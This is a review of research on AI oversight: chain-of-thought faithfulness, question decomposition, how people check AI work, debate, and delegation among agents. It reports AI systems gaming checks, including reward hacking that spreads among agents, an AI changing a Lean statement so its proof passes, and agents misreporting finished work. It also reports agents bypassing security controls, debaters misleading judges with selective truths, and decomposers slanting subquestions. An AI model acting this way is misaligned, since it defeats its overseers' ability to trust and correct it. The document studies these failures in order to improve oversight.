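Andreas Stuhlmüller, who headed Ought, wanted visible reasoning to be complete and causally responsible for the conclusion, and he saw dividing it into steps that don't share the larger context as a way to enforce both. A consideration that appears in no step can't reach the later ones, and the conclusion can depend only on the steps' answers.

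Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, set out three conditions for a faithful chain of thought. P is the prompt, C the written steps and A the answer:

- The steps are *sufficient* if someone who reads only them can predict the answer. The remaining uncertainty, H(A | C), is then low.
- They are *complete* if the prompt tells that reader almost nothing more about the answer, so that I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
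- They are *necessary* if changing them changes the answer.

When a fixed program computes the answer from the steps alone, the steps are guaranteed to be complete. A chain of thought may be incomplete, because the model can still read the prompt as it writes its answer. These conditions are better at detecting ignored steps than distorted ones. The false figure of 280,000 meets all three conditions because the total does depend on it.

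Consistent steps do not prove faithfulness either. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) studied driving models that describe the scene, justify a manoeuvre, choose it and plot a path in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* They show that a model whose path comes only from these steps would pass any perfect test of consistency, but a model that works out its path in some other way could pass too. Overwriting a step reveals more, because changing "keep lane" to "turn right" should make a faithful model's path turn right.

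### One model prompted in three ways

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared three ways for an early Claude model to answer 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. The model wrote an ordinary chain of thought, asked and answered subquestions in one context, or answered each subquestion in a new context. With separate contexts, the copy that worked out when Paramore formed never saw the original question.

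The researchers cut the steps short to see how early the model's answer stopped changing. They also planted a mistake in one step and had the model continue. Finally, they added a remark to the question that suggested a wrong answer. The reasoning in the samples they read never referred to this remark.

| | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
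| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting steps short (higher means more reliance on them) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost to a wrong hint, in points | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

With separate contexts, the model was about four points less accurate than with a chain of thought, but two points more accurate than when it answered without any steps.

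Asking subquestions and separating them seem to have had different effects. Asking subquestions in a single context accounted for most of the increased sensitivity to planted mistakes, but the hint then lowered the model's accuracy by more than the 16.6 points it lost when answering without steps. Only separating the subquestions reduced the loss, which was still substantial. The model saw the original question again when it combined the answers, so it could still ignore any that didn't fit. In another test, where "A" was the correct answer in every worked example in the prompt, the three methods did about equally well.

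Tests that alter the steps can also mislead. *CRoS* (2026) argues that cutting a chain short removes information as well as reasoning, so the answer may change only because the model had less information. A model that notices a planted mistake and corrects it will also look unfaithful. When researchers used such tests as training rewards, models learned to write less informative steps or to correct themselves less.

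### Repairing the step that failed

If each step's output feeds into the next, an overseer can trace a wrong answer to the step that caused it. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues at Ought did this with questions about medical trials in *Iterated Decomposition* (2023). Their first program picked the most relevant paragraph of a paper, then used it to decide whether the trial had a placebo and what the placebo was. It answered the first question correctly for 71% of 48 trials.

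All 14 failures involved trials that did have a placebo. The recorded steps showed that the program had never picked the paragraph with the clearest evidence of it, and in ten cases had picked one with no evidence at all. The researchers then had the model answer the question for every paragraph and combined the answers, which raised accuracy to 98%. Correct descriptions of the placebo rose from 25% to 65%, though on only 20 trials. With similar repairs, accuracy rose from 53% to 70% on whether participants had kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about language-processing papers.

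The new program also listed the groups in each trial and asked whether any had received a placebo, much as the researchers did when they read a paper. The records showed that these steps contributed almost nothing to the improvement, but someone who had seen only the program's plan might have thought they caused it.

Reppert and colleagues always had the correct answers, so they knew which records to open. An overseer without an answer key would have to find the failures first. The records also show which paragraph the model picked at a step but not why, since each step is still performed by a model whose inner workings nobody can read.

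### Does separation still cost accuracy?

No published study seems to have repeated the 2023 comparison with current reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. Reasoning in a single context is still often unfaithful. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. The rate varies a lot between models. Jia and colleagues found that when a hint changed the answer, one small model acknowledged the hint 89% of the time and another 54%.

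Prescribing the steps doesn't guarantee that a model uses them. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026), models followed set steps for handling retrieved documents that might be false. Corrupting those steps cut the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 78% to 28%. It made little difference to three Claude models, even though the procedure had made them more accurate too. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes an agent that had to accept a premise denying human-caused climate change and still gave almost the same answer. The agent was right to resist the premise, but its written steps no longer explained its answer.

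The effect of separation on accuracy now seems to depend on the model. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested six models on 499 pictures of scenes that defy common sense, each paired with a false text about it. One call to a model described the picture, and a second call answered a question from the description and the text. Hiding the text from the first call raised accuracy from 63.7% to 84.2% for GPT-5.1 but lowered it from 64.0% to 58.8% for Kimi-K2.5. The other four models gained between 3.5 and 8.2 points, though one of them did even better when it saw everything at once. The experiment measured accuracy, not faithfulness, and its pictures and texts were deliberately misleading.

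Unrelated material can also make a model less careful. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five reasoning models olympiad-level mathematics problems, either alone or in pairs. On paired problems, accuracy was about 10 to 20 points lower and the models wrote less reasoning per problem. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy, for instance, fell from 74.5% to 62.4%. A model working on a subtask in its own context might therefore check its work more thoroughly. But neither problem in a pair helped solve the other, so separating them removed no information the models needed.

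Separation can improve accuracy when it removes something misleading or distracting, and reduce it when it removes evidence needed for one of the parts, as happened with the film reviews. The four-point loss in 2023 is therefore not a constant effect of separation.

Training may make the reasoning in a single, undivided context more faithful. Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems so that it learned only through the text of its reasoning. It was as accurate as a model trained the ordinary way and followed wrong hints about as often, but when it did, the hint appeared in its reasoning about 90% of the time. Ordinary training made the influence of hints harder to see. *ReFIne* (2025) trained models to set out their facts and plan in separate sections, which lowered one 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by between 1 and 4.5 points. The paper leaves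 open whether the text reflects the model's internal computation.

### A correct verdict on a different statement

Even when every step is faithful, a checker may be checking a different claim from the author's. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) distinguishes the author's claim, the artefact that a tool checks, and the tool's verdict. In mathematics, the artefact may be a statement in the formal language Lean. If Lean accepts a proof of the statement, the statement is true, but an AI usually translated the statement from the author's text and may have changed its meaning.

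One example is the claim that the largest value of f(x) = xe<sup>−x</sup>, for x of zero or more, is 0.37. The slope is (1 − x)e<sup>−x</sup>, so the function rises until x = 1 and then falls. Its largest value is 1/e, or about 0.36788, so the claim is true only if 0.37 is rounded. An AI that needs a proof to pass could choose the rounded version, and Lean would correctly accept the proof.

Suppose the next part of the argument is that f(x) must equal 0.369 somewhere, because f rises smoothly from 0 to 0.37. That follows if 0.37 is exact, so a checker who takes the earlier result as given will approve it. Both parts have now passed, but f never reaches 0.369. The error arose between the two parts, when the rounded value 0.37 was treated as exact.

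Eigner and colleagues' system tested both readings in Lean, refuting the exact one and proving the rounded one. Only the author can say which one they meant.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports such changes in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. For one estimate, the written paper requires control of four more derivatives than it bounds, while the closest Lean version requires five and so proves something weaker. The main theorem stands because Lean checked it, but the check doesn't cover every intermediate result in the paper.

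The AI may also keep the theorem but change the argument. Bastounis and colleagues gave a ChatGPT model a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised this as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The model corrected the factors and returned a valid Lean proof. An author who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might think the original argument was sound. Such repairs are likely when an AI keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it.

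Eigner and colleagues recommend fixing the list of claims before any tool runs, writing each tool's version of a claim from the original wording, and translating every artefact literally back into ordinary language. They also suggest changing one condition at a time and running the check again. If the check still passes without a condition that should matter, the artefact never used that condition. In their system, the same AI writes all the versions, so it could misread a claim the same way each time. They have tried the system on only two claims, without the final audit.

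### Questions chosen to give the wanted answer

Separate contexts limit what the workers know, but the decomposer still reads the whole request. Suppose someone asks whether department A should renew its cleaning contract, and mentions that the director would like to. The decomposer asks whether the firm has missed a day this year and whether it charges less than its most expensive rival. Two workers who know nothing about the director truthfully answer no and yes, and the recommendation is to renew. The recommendation does depend on their answers, but the record doesn't show why the decomposer didn't ask about the cheapest rival.

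Radhakrishnan and colleagues expected separation to reduce bias only if the subquestions themselves didn't contain it. Their method also let the model revise its list of subquestions after reading earlier answers, and decide when it had enough. A decomposer with a preferred conclusion could keep asking until the answers supported it. Fixing all the questions in advance would prevent that, but the first list could already be slanted. An overseer could have the decomposer divide the request twice, with the director's preference reversed the second time. If the questions consistently change with the preference over several such trials, the preference is influencing the division.

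This test works only for influences that come from the request. If training has taught a model to favour its developer's products, the decomposer and all the workers may share that preference, no matter what is left out of their contexts.

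## How well people find errors when work is shown in steps

In experiments, people often misjudge single steps, even simple ones, although the theorems about debate and spot checks mostly assume that people correctly judge a step they look at. The error rate depends on how the work is laid out, what else people can see and whether they already know the AI's answer.

### Four layouts of the same steps

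In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had 125 undergraduates check AI-written solutions to school arithmetic problems. One problem asked for the floor area of a bathroom, given the number of six-inch tiles along each side. Each student checked ten solutions of four to seven steps. Nine of the ten contained an error, such as a wrong unit conversion or a missing step. The students had to say whether each solution was right and, if not, which step was wrong.

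Each student saw only one layout: plain text, text with coloured numbers that appeared one step at a time, a version written like computer code, or a graph with lines showing which quantities went into each calculation.

| Layout | Correct verdicts | Wrong step found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Coloured text, step by step | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
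| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Students took no longer with the new layouts, and the small time savings could be due to chance. The verdicts are hard to interpret, because a student who rejected every solution without reading it would have scored 90%, better than any of the four groups. Finding the wrong step is a fairer test, because a random guess would succeed at most a quarter of the time. On that test, students who saw the graph scored 19 percentage points higher than those who saw plain text.

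We can't tell how much of this came from the graph itself, because all three new layouts also had a side panel summarising the problem's key numbers. Zhou and colleagues also report the same test statistic for verdicts, wrong steps and times, so at least two of those figures are probably mistakes. Even with the graph, students missed about one in seven wrong steps, although the problems used arithmetic they had learned as children.

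### A document, three passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when checkers see less of the source. They asked 162 people to judge 15 facts each, which an AI had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong, because the researchers had told the AI to make some up. One group could read the full article, another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the AI's answer, and the third saw only an AI's explanation of the answer.

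| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per fact | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Facts accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong facts caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right facts accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The last two rows follow from the published averages if exactly 30% of the facts were wrong. The share of wrong facts caught is then

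½ + (correct judgments − facts accepted) / 0.6.

The groups' overall accuracy differed so little that chance could explain the difference, but they made very different mistakes. People with an explanation accepted nearly everything and missed about six in ten of the wrong facts. They were as confident as the others, and they had more trust in the AI that had extracted the facts.

People who saw only the three paragraphs were more than a quarter faster than those with the full article and caught at least as many false claims, though they also rejected more true ones. One false claim was that feeding predators elsewhere had raised the breeding success of the capercaillie, a large grouse, by 35%. The figure in the article is 130% more chicks per hen, so anyone who sees the paragraph containing it can reject the claim.

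Paragraphs seemed to work less well for lists and summaries, which draw on several parts of an article. On these, people given the full article were more accurate than people given an explanation or paragraphs, although the difference from paragraphs was not statistically clear. Ought's judges also had trouble with evidence scattered through a film review.

The explanations were also rather one-sided. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but had instructed that AI to justify the answer. Although it sometimes objected anyway, the result mainly shows what happens when people hear the case for an answer without the case against it.

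### Do explanations help or only persuade?

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave 19 undergraduates a model's answers to 40 competition-style mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. Each student judged eight answers without the model's reasoning and eight others with it. The students were right 83.6% of the time without the reasoning (about 127 of 152 judgments) and 80.9% of the time with it (about 123 of 152). A difference of four judgments doesn't show that the reasoning did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

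These students could evidently work out many of the answers themselves. AI raters that had to reply without reasoning first improved from 55.0% to 84.8% when they saw the model's reasoning. An explanation therefore seems most useful to a checker who could not judge the answer without it. Many overseers are in that position, but a checker who depends on the explanation is also easier to mislead.

Zhu and colleagues separate help from persuasion by sorting answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether the rater judged it correctly without an explanation. They then measure the rater's accuracy in each group when the explanation is shown, and average the four results. A rater who accepts every answer gets 100% in the two groups of right answers and 0% in the other two, for a score of 50%, however accurate the model is.

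With AI raters, this score tended to be lower for more accurate models. Training a model on people's preferences could also make its wrong answers harder to reject. Raters first judged answers from Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter model, without explanations. When they then saw the explanation for a wrong answer they had accepted, they rejected it 71.7% of the time before the model's preference training and 60.2% of the time after. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training makes the reasoning behind wrong answers read more smoothly, which removes clues that something is wrong.

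Rewording the explanations did not fix this, but new information helped, such as a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same problem. An opponent in a debate is supposed to supply such information.

### Giving each item to the better judge

Overseers can also divide a large set of checks between people and an AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a team mostly from Google DeepMind tried this on 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed.

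The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of people about 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is the share of sentences handed over times the difference in accuracy:

280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 points.

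The researchers picked the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, which probably flatters the result slightly.

They then tested nine ways for the AI to help people with the difficult sentences, with about 72 people in each group. When people saw the AI's reasoning about each claim together with its verdicts, they did much better where the AI was right and significantly worse where it was wrong. Only a list of search results with selected quotations clearly raised overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It improved judgments where the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm where it was wrong. Showing people two AI explanations for opposite verdicts, a very short debate, made no clear difference.

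Combining the AI's confident verdicts with those of people who saw the quotations gave 91.3%. However, some of these people had practised in earlier rounds, while the 89.3% came from the first round. In a later round, practised people with no help brought the combination to 90.3%, and the quotations no longer made a difference. Practice may therefore account for some of the apparent benefit of the quotations. Showing the practised people the AI's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate.

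### When the subtasks leave out the question

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller gain from combining people and AI. They collected 1,886 questions on science, facts, long texts and deception by AI assistants, and compared 420 people with the model GPT-5-mini. On the 952 questions in the main test, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and people 49.9%. The best combination reached 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence did not reliably show which ones. On the deception questions, its confidence was unrelated to whether it was right.

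Xu and colleagues also tried dividing the questions themselves, using 122 questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence. The model split each question into about nine subtasks, answered the ones it had high confidence in, left the rest to people, and then combined the answers. The table gives the number of correct answers for four types of question and for the whole set.

| Type of question | Questions | People alone | AI alone | With subtasks |
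|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up facts | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Reading long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Detecting deception | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| Whole set | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

The numbers are small, but the failures on deception are instructive. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the conversation into ten subtasks on gardening topics such as weeds and keeping cats away. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another case, an agent had moved money to an unauthorised account, and the 14 subtasks covered things like spreadsheet columns and payment checks. The model was confident about all 14 and sent none to a person.

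The error here was in how the task was divided, as with the missing department C in the company's accounts. People could have answered every subtask correctly and been no closer to the right verdict. The model also selected which subtasks people would answer. On some science questions, its confidence was at least 90% on every subtask, so people answered none of them, and the final answer was still wrong.

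Xu and colleagues propose telling the model to write subtasks about the assistant's behaviour, or showing people the whole conversation with suspicious passages marked. The second option would let people judge the conversation as a whole, though they might pay less attention to passages the model had not marked.

### People who already know the AI's answer

Overseers often know what the AI has concluded before they start checking, and may then look for reasons to agree. *Confirmation bias* reports two studies of this by Gabriel Recchia and colleagues, who told people that an AI was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions, which each had two possible answers and covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

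In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, then questioned GPT-3.5 and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have done better by copying the AI's answers. Half of them had first read AI-written arguments for both answers. Reading the arguments made no clear difference overall, but the people who read them were right more often when the AI was wrong.

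In the second study, 106 freelancers had much more time. Each read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each answer online. Half of them also received a list of smaller questions to look up for each answer, which the AI had written to help them check it. For a Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", the list began with the exact meanings of the two words that the translators might have used for crying.

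The lists did not help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Ten more people, who did the same research without seeing any AI answer, also scored 73%. Experts thought only about 40% of the listed questions were likely to point a layperson in a useful direction.

People also became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. *Confirmation bias* suggests that they counted support for any claim in the answer as support for its conclusion. This is especially dangerous when people check work in parts, because most parts of a wrong answer can be true. A person who confirms nine of ten claims may feel that the answer is nearly proven, even though whether it is correct depends on the tenth.

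Samuel Bowman and colleagues published a more encouraging result in 2022, in which people who talked to a model did better than either people or the model alone. *Confirmation bias* reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people were less likely to be right if they had exchanged more than one message with the model. It suggests that many people may have simply answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

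A person and a model can score higher together than either does alone, even if the person finds no flaws in the model's work. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions with four options each, and a model is right 60% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. By guessing the rest, the person would get about 48 right, and the model alone would get 60. Together they would get 72, because the person answers 30 correctly and copies the model on the other 70, of which 42 are right. If the model later learns those 30 answers too, the pair will do no better than the model alone.

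The reanalysis doesn't prove that people did this, since they may also have talked longer about harder questions. It doesn't explain why people and the model also did better together on questions about long stories. But it shows that a team can do better than either member alone without anyone being good at catching errors.

### Two error rates for each check

Theorists can allow for human mistakes by giving each check two error rates. The first, s, is how often a correctly performed check still passes a false claim, for example because the part picked at random had no error. The second, h, is how often the person makes a mistake in performing the check. Better rules can lower s, while h depends on the person and on how the work is presented.

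Suppose a debate has five rounds. In each round, a false claim leads to a smaller false claim unless the check fails, so a liar needs only one failed check to escape. Let s be 2% and h be 5%, assume that all the errors are independent, and take the worst case, in which every human mistake helps the liar. The chance that the false claim survives is then

1 − [(1 − s)(1 − h)]<sup>5</sup> = 1 − 0.931<sup>5</sup> ≈ 30%.

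With perfect rules, s would be zero, but the liar would still escape 23% of the time. Halving the human error rate without changing the original rules would reduce the liar's escape rate to 20%, so in this example, halving people's mistakes would help more than perfecting the rules.

If any human mistake can also lead to the rejection of a true claim, an honest debater loses up to 23% of the time. Holding three separate debates and taking the majority verdict would reduce the liar's chance of winning to about 22% and the honest debater's risk of losing to about 13%, assuming the three judges make their mistakes independently. But judges who have all read the same confident answer beforehand may well make the same mistake.

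A single value of h is also too simple, because people misjudge true and false claims at different rates. Suppose an argument has five steps, a different person checks each one, and all five must pass. With the rates estimated from Irons and colleagues, a sound argument would pass 62% of the time if checkers had the full article, 42% with three paragraphs and 91% with an AI explanation. A false step would get past its checker 26%, 19% and 60% of the time, respectively. An overseer who wanted few false alarms might choose the explanations without noticing how many false steps checkers would then miss.

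### True statements that mislead

A judge who makes no mistakes about individual statements can still form a false belief, because a debater chooses which true statements to make and the judge may treat them as typical. In the physics debates that Barnes and Christiano ran, dishonest debaters used true claims to mislead the judge about the question under debate. They could mislead the judge in the same way about questions that nobody is debating.

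Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether department A overspent. Alice mentions in passing that department B paid five invoices late. This is true, but B paid its other 195 invoices on time. A judge who takes the five for a random sample will think that B usually pays late. Five invoices drawn at random from the 200 would all be late about once in 34 tries if half of the 200 were late, but only about once in 2.5 billion tries if just five were.

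Bob has no false statement to attack. He could point out that department B paid the other 195 on time, but this would not help him win a debate about department A, and with limited space he would probably leave it out. The extra question that Barnes and Christiano added to each round doesn't solve this, because it is only about who has the better answer to the question under debate. The judge can therefore reach the right verdict on department A and still form a false belief about department B.

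The order of true statements can also mislead, as in the rearranged book summaries. If Alice mentions department B's new manager just before the five late invoices, the judge may blame the manager for invoices that predate the manager's arrival. To avoid relying on such impressions, an overseer can write down which question each debate settled and treat anything else learned from it as unchecked.

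## What is lost when one agent hands work to others

When an orchestrator divides a task among subagents, it creates several *hand-offs*, in which one agent gives instructions or results to another. Each hand-off leaves out some information, which an overseer may need to find an error.

### One title among five

In one experiment in *Lost in Delegation*, GPT-5 had to find the release years of several books, including *The Night We Met*, a 2026 book by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 was the orchestrator and could not search the web, so it wrote instructions for subagents that could. It told one to find the release year of the song "The Night We Met" by Lord Huron, and the subagent correctly answered 2015.

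| Step | What moves on | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator writes an instruction | One title, now described as a song | The user's own words and the other titles |
| The subagent searches in a new context and replies | A final answer | Search results, pages that would not open, other possible answers |
| The orchestrator merges the replies | One year for each title | The instructions it wrote, and any doubts or repeated requests |
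| The person reads the result | A list of years | Everything above |

The user had not mentioned a song. The other titles might have suggested that this one was a book too, but the subagent couldn't see them. Its answer was right for the instruction it received, so a checker who compared the answer with that instruction would find no fault. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the instruction with the original request. Later steps don't restore the missing information, just as they don't restore a detail that a layered summary drops.

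The same separation can be useful when it keeps a misleading hint from the agents that do the work. Overseers therefore shouldn't always want every agent to see everything, but they do need to be able to find out what each agent saw.

### Looking up facts with and without subagents

*Lost in Delegation* tested how often such losses lead to wrong answers. The four models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120b and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. They looked up when books came out, how old Nobel laureates were when they received their prizes, how fast economies grew, and when products went on sale. Half the tests used facts from before the models' training data ended, and half used facts from 2025 and 2026.

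Each model worked in four set-ups. It answered from memory, searched the web itself, acted as an orchestrator that had to delegate every item, or acted as an orchestrator that could choose which items to delegate. The subagents were copies of the same model. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

| Set-up | Older facts | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent with web search | 0.77 | 0.75 |
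| Orchestrator must delegate | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Orchestrator may delegate | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Delegation made little difference for older facts but lowered scores by about ten percentage points for newer ones. A shortage of searches doesn't explain this, because for five books a single agent could make ten searches, while an orchestrator could call ten subagents that could make two each, or twenty in total.

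Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. On items about recent economic growth, GPT-5 was right 89% of the time alone and 35% when it had to delegate. Qwen, usually the weakest model, did better with compulsory delegation in six of its eight tests. When orchestrators could choose whether to delegate, they answered 21% of items from memory, sometimes wrongly.

Some of the damage came from details that orchestrators added to their instructions. When GPT-5 had to delegate and specified what kind of work a title was, it was right 93% of the time for older books and 6% of the time for newer ones. A single agent makes such mistakes too, but it can still see the original request when its search results don't fit. A subagent told to look for a film called *The Calamity Club* found the 2026 novel of that name three times in its search results but still guessed 1913, and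 the orchestrator accepted that answer.

Orchestrators also didn't learn about obstacles. In one case, an orchestrator told a subagent to use the World Bank's website, which blocked the subagent. The subagent didn't report this, so the orchestrator sent more requests that failed in the same way. When a website blocked access, single agents still got about 73% of the affected items right, compared with 54% under compulsory delegation and 52% under optional delegation. The affected items differed between set-ups, so part of this gap may be due to differences in difficulty.

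Orchestrators rarely rejected correct answers from subagents, disputing at most 0.3% of them. In one case, a subagent correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator put the date at 2022 and rejected the answer. More often, orchestrators requested the same information again, which happened after 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% of those about newer ones. These repeats wasted effort but did not necessarily cause errors.

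One remedy is to tell subagents to report every page they could not open. On requests about recent economic growth, this raised GPT-5's accuracy from 35% to 44% when delegation was compulsory and from 43% to 51% when it was optional, still far below the 89% it reached alone. GPT-OSS's accuracy fell from 73% to 64% and from 70% to 62%, respectively. Each test had only 30 requests, so chance may account for some of these changes, but reporting an obstacle isn't enough if the orchestrator doesn't know what to do about it.

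Forbidding orchestrators to add details could also backfire. One orchestrator added the correct author of a book called *Sebring*, which helped its subagent find the right work. Sending back everything the subagent did would preserve the missing information, but it would fill the orchestrator's context with the material that delegation was supposed to keep out.

All four models date from 2025, so these figures may not describe current models. The tasks were also unusually easy to divide, because each fact was independent of the others. When the parts of a task depend on one another, orchestrators have more information to pass on and can therefore omit more of it.

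### How errors spread in different arrangements

MAST, a catalogue of failures in multi-agent systems, covers 1,642 records of work by seven such systems. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it distinguishes 14 kinds of failure, which come from the system's design, misunderstandings between agents, or the checking of results. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that some of these failures, including distortion of a task's scope, get worse when every agent has a private context.

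Agents in an orchestrated system usually do different jobs rather than independently reviewing the same work. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that they therefore provide no redundancy. If five subagents each look up one book for a list and one gets it wrong, the other four can't outvote it, so the list is right only if all five are.

How errors spread also depends on who checks what. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four arrangements of several agents across 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, using the same instructions, tools and computing budgets. When agents worked independently and nobody checked their results before combining them, errors grew by a factor of 17.2. When a central agent checked the results first, errors grew by a factor of 4.4.

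Whether several agents did better than one depended heavily on the task. On a financial analysis task that divided well, centrally coordinated agents performed 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step constrained the next, every arrangement of several agents did 39% to 70% worse. Kim and colleagues explain that agents must compress what they know into messages, and that sharing a fixed budget leaves each agent less for reasoning.

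Adding agents also tended to reduce performance once a single agent scored above about 45%. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, calls such a threshold a practical rule for choosing a system, not a universal law. The statistical model behind these results explains only about 37% of the variation in performance. The rule fits some of the delegated search results, where models that were strong alone mostly lost accuracy when they delegated and Qwen mostly gained. But Qwen also improved on older Nobel prizes, where it had already scored 82% alone.

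Delegation can still help when an orchestrator can call on models with different strengths. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models eight types of task to orchestrate, such as reviewing papers and finding the cause of a computer failure. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 33.1 points as an orchestrator and 23.8 alone. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the work, because when orchestrating, Haiku could also assign parts to other models.

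Gao and colleagues also had an AI judge rate how well each orchestrator divided the task, assigned the parts and merged the results. Merging scored lowest overall, and weaker models had particular trouble with it. The difference was largest when models had to write a long survey from several papers or fill in a table from web searches. An overseer who checks only the subagents' replies would miss errors that appear when the orchestrator merges those replies.

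### Failures that users notice and failures they miss

Users often find out about a bad hand-off some time after the agent says it has finished. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an agent reported that it had updated 15 files, and the user later found that one of them had not changed. Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and used a language model to find 6,623 descriptions of failures. They sorted these descriptions into 23 kinds, and about one in ten of the descriptions involved an agent that misreported its own actions.

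The researchers then described some of these failures to 73 experienced users, who rated how serious each one was and how easy it would be to notice. Users expected more serious kinds of failure to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). The serious failures they expected to miss included bypassing a security control, taking a major step without asking, creating subagents without permission and misreporting completed work.

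These ratings are opinions about short stories, and only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure. People who said they had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than did people who hadn't experienced it but thought it could happen. This may be partly because people who experienced a failure without noticing it would say it had never happened to them. For the same reason, we can't learn from the Reddit posts how often agents misreport their work.

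Asking users whether anything went wrong is also a poor way to find failures. Before reading the stories, only 36 of the 73 users could describe a specific failure of this sort, and their accounts covered 14 of the 23 kinds. After reading them, the users together reported experiencing all 23. An overseer would probably learn more by asking specific questions, such as "Did the agent change any file you had not mentioned?"

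Agents may also leave out information when they have no reason to hide it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, researchers told groups of AI agents to maximise their joint revenue. Groups of OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while groups of the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information from other agents though they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing helped these models, while weaker models did better with explicit rules about what to send. A single instruction to "report problems" may therefore work for one model and fail for another, as it did with GPT-5 and GPT-OSS.

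After an agent had changed too much, one user in Mittal and colleagues' study started reading the list of file changes before accepting them, instead of trusting the agent's summary. Mittal and colleagues recommend that software provide such evidence directly, for example as screenshots or short recordings.

### When agents see one another cheat

If missing information causes errors, one response is to let agents see one another's work, but they may then also copy one another's misconduct. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this risk in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, each a separate run of a model on a programming problem.

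Each problem came with tests for the program, but one test accepted only a wrong answer, so a correct program would always fail it. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or report the fault. An agent cheated if it made its program return the wrong answer to pass.

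In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record that showed each program and whether it had passed the tests. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

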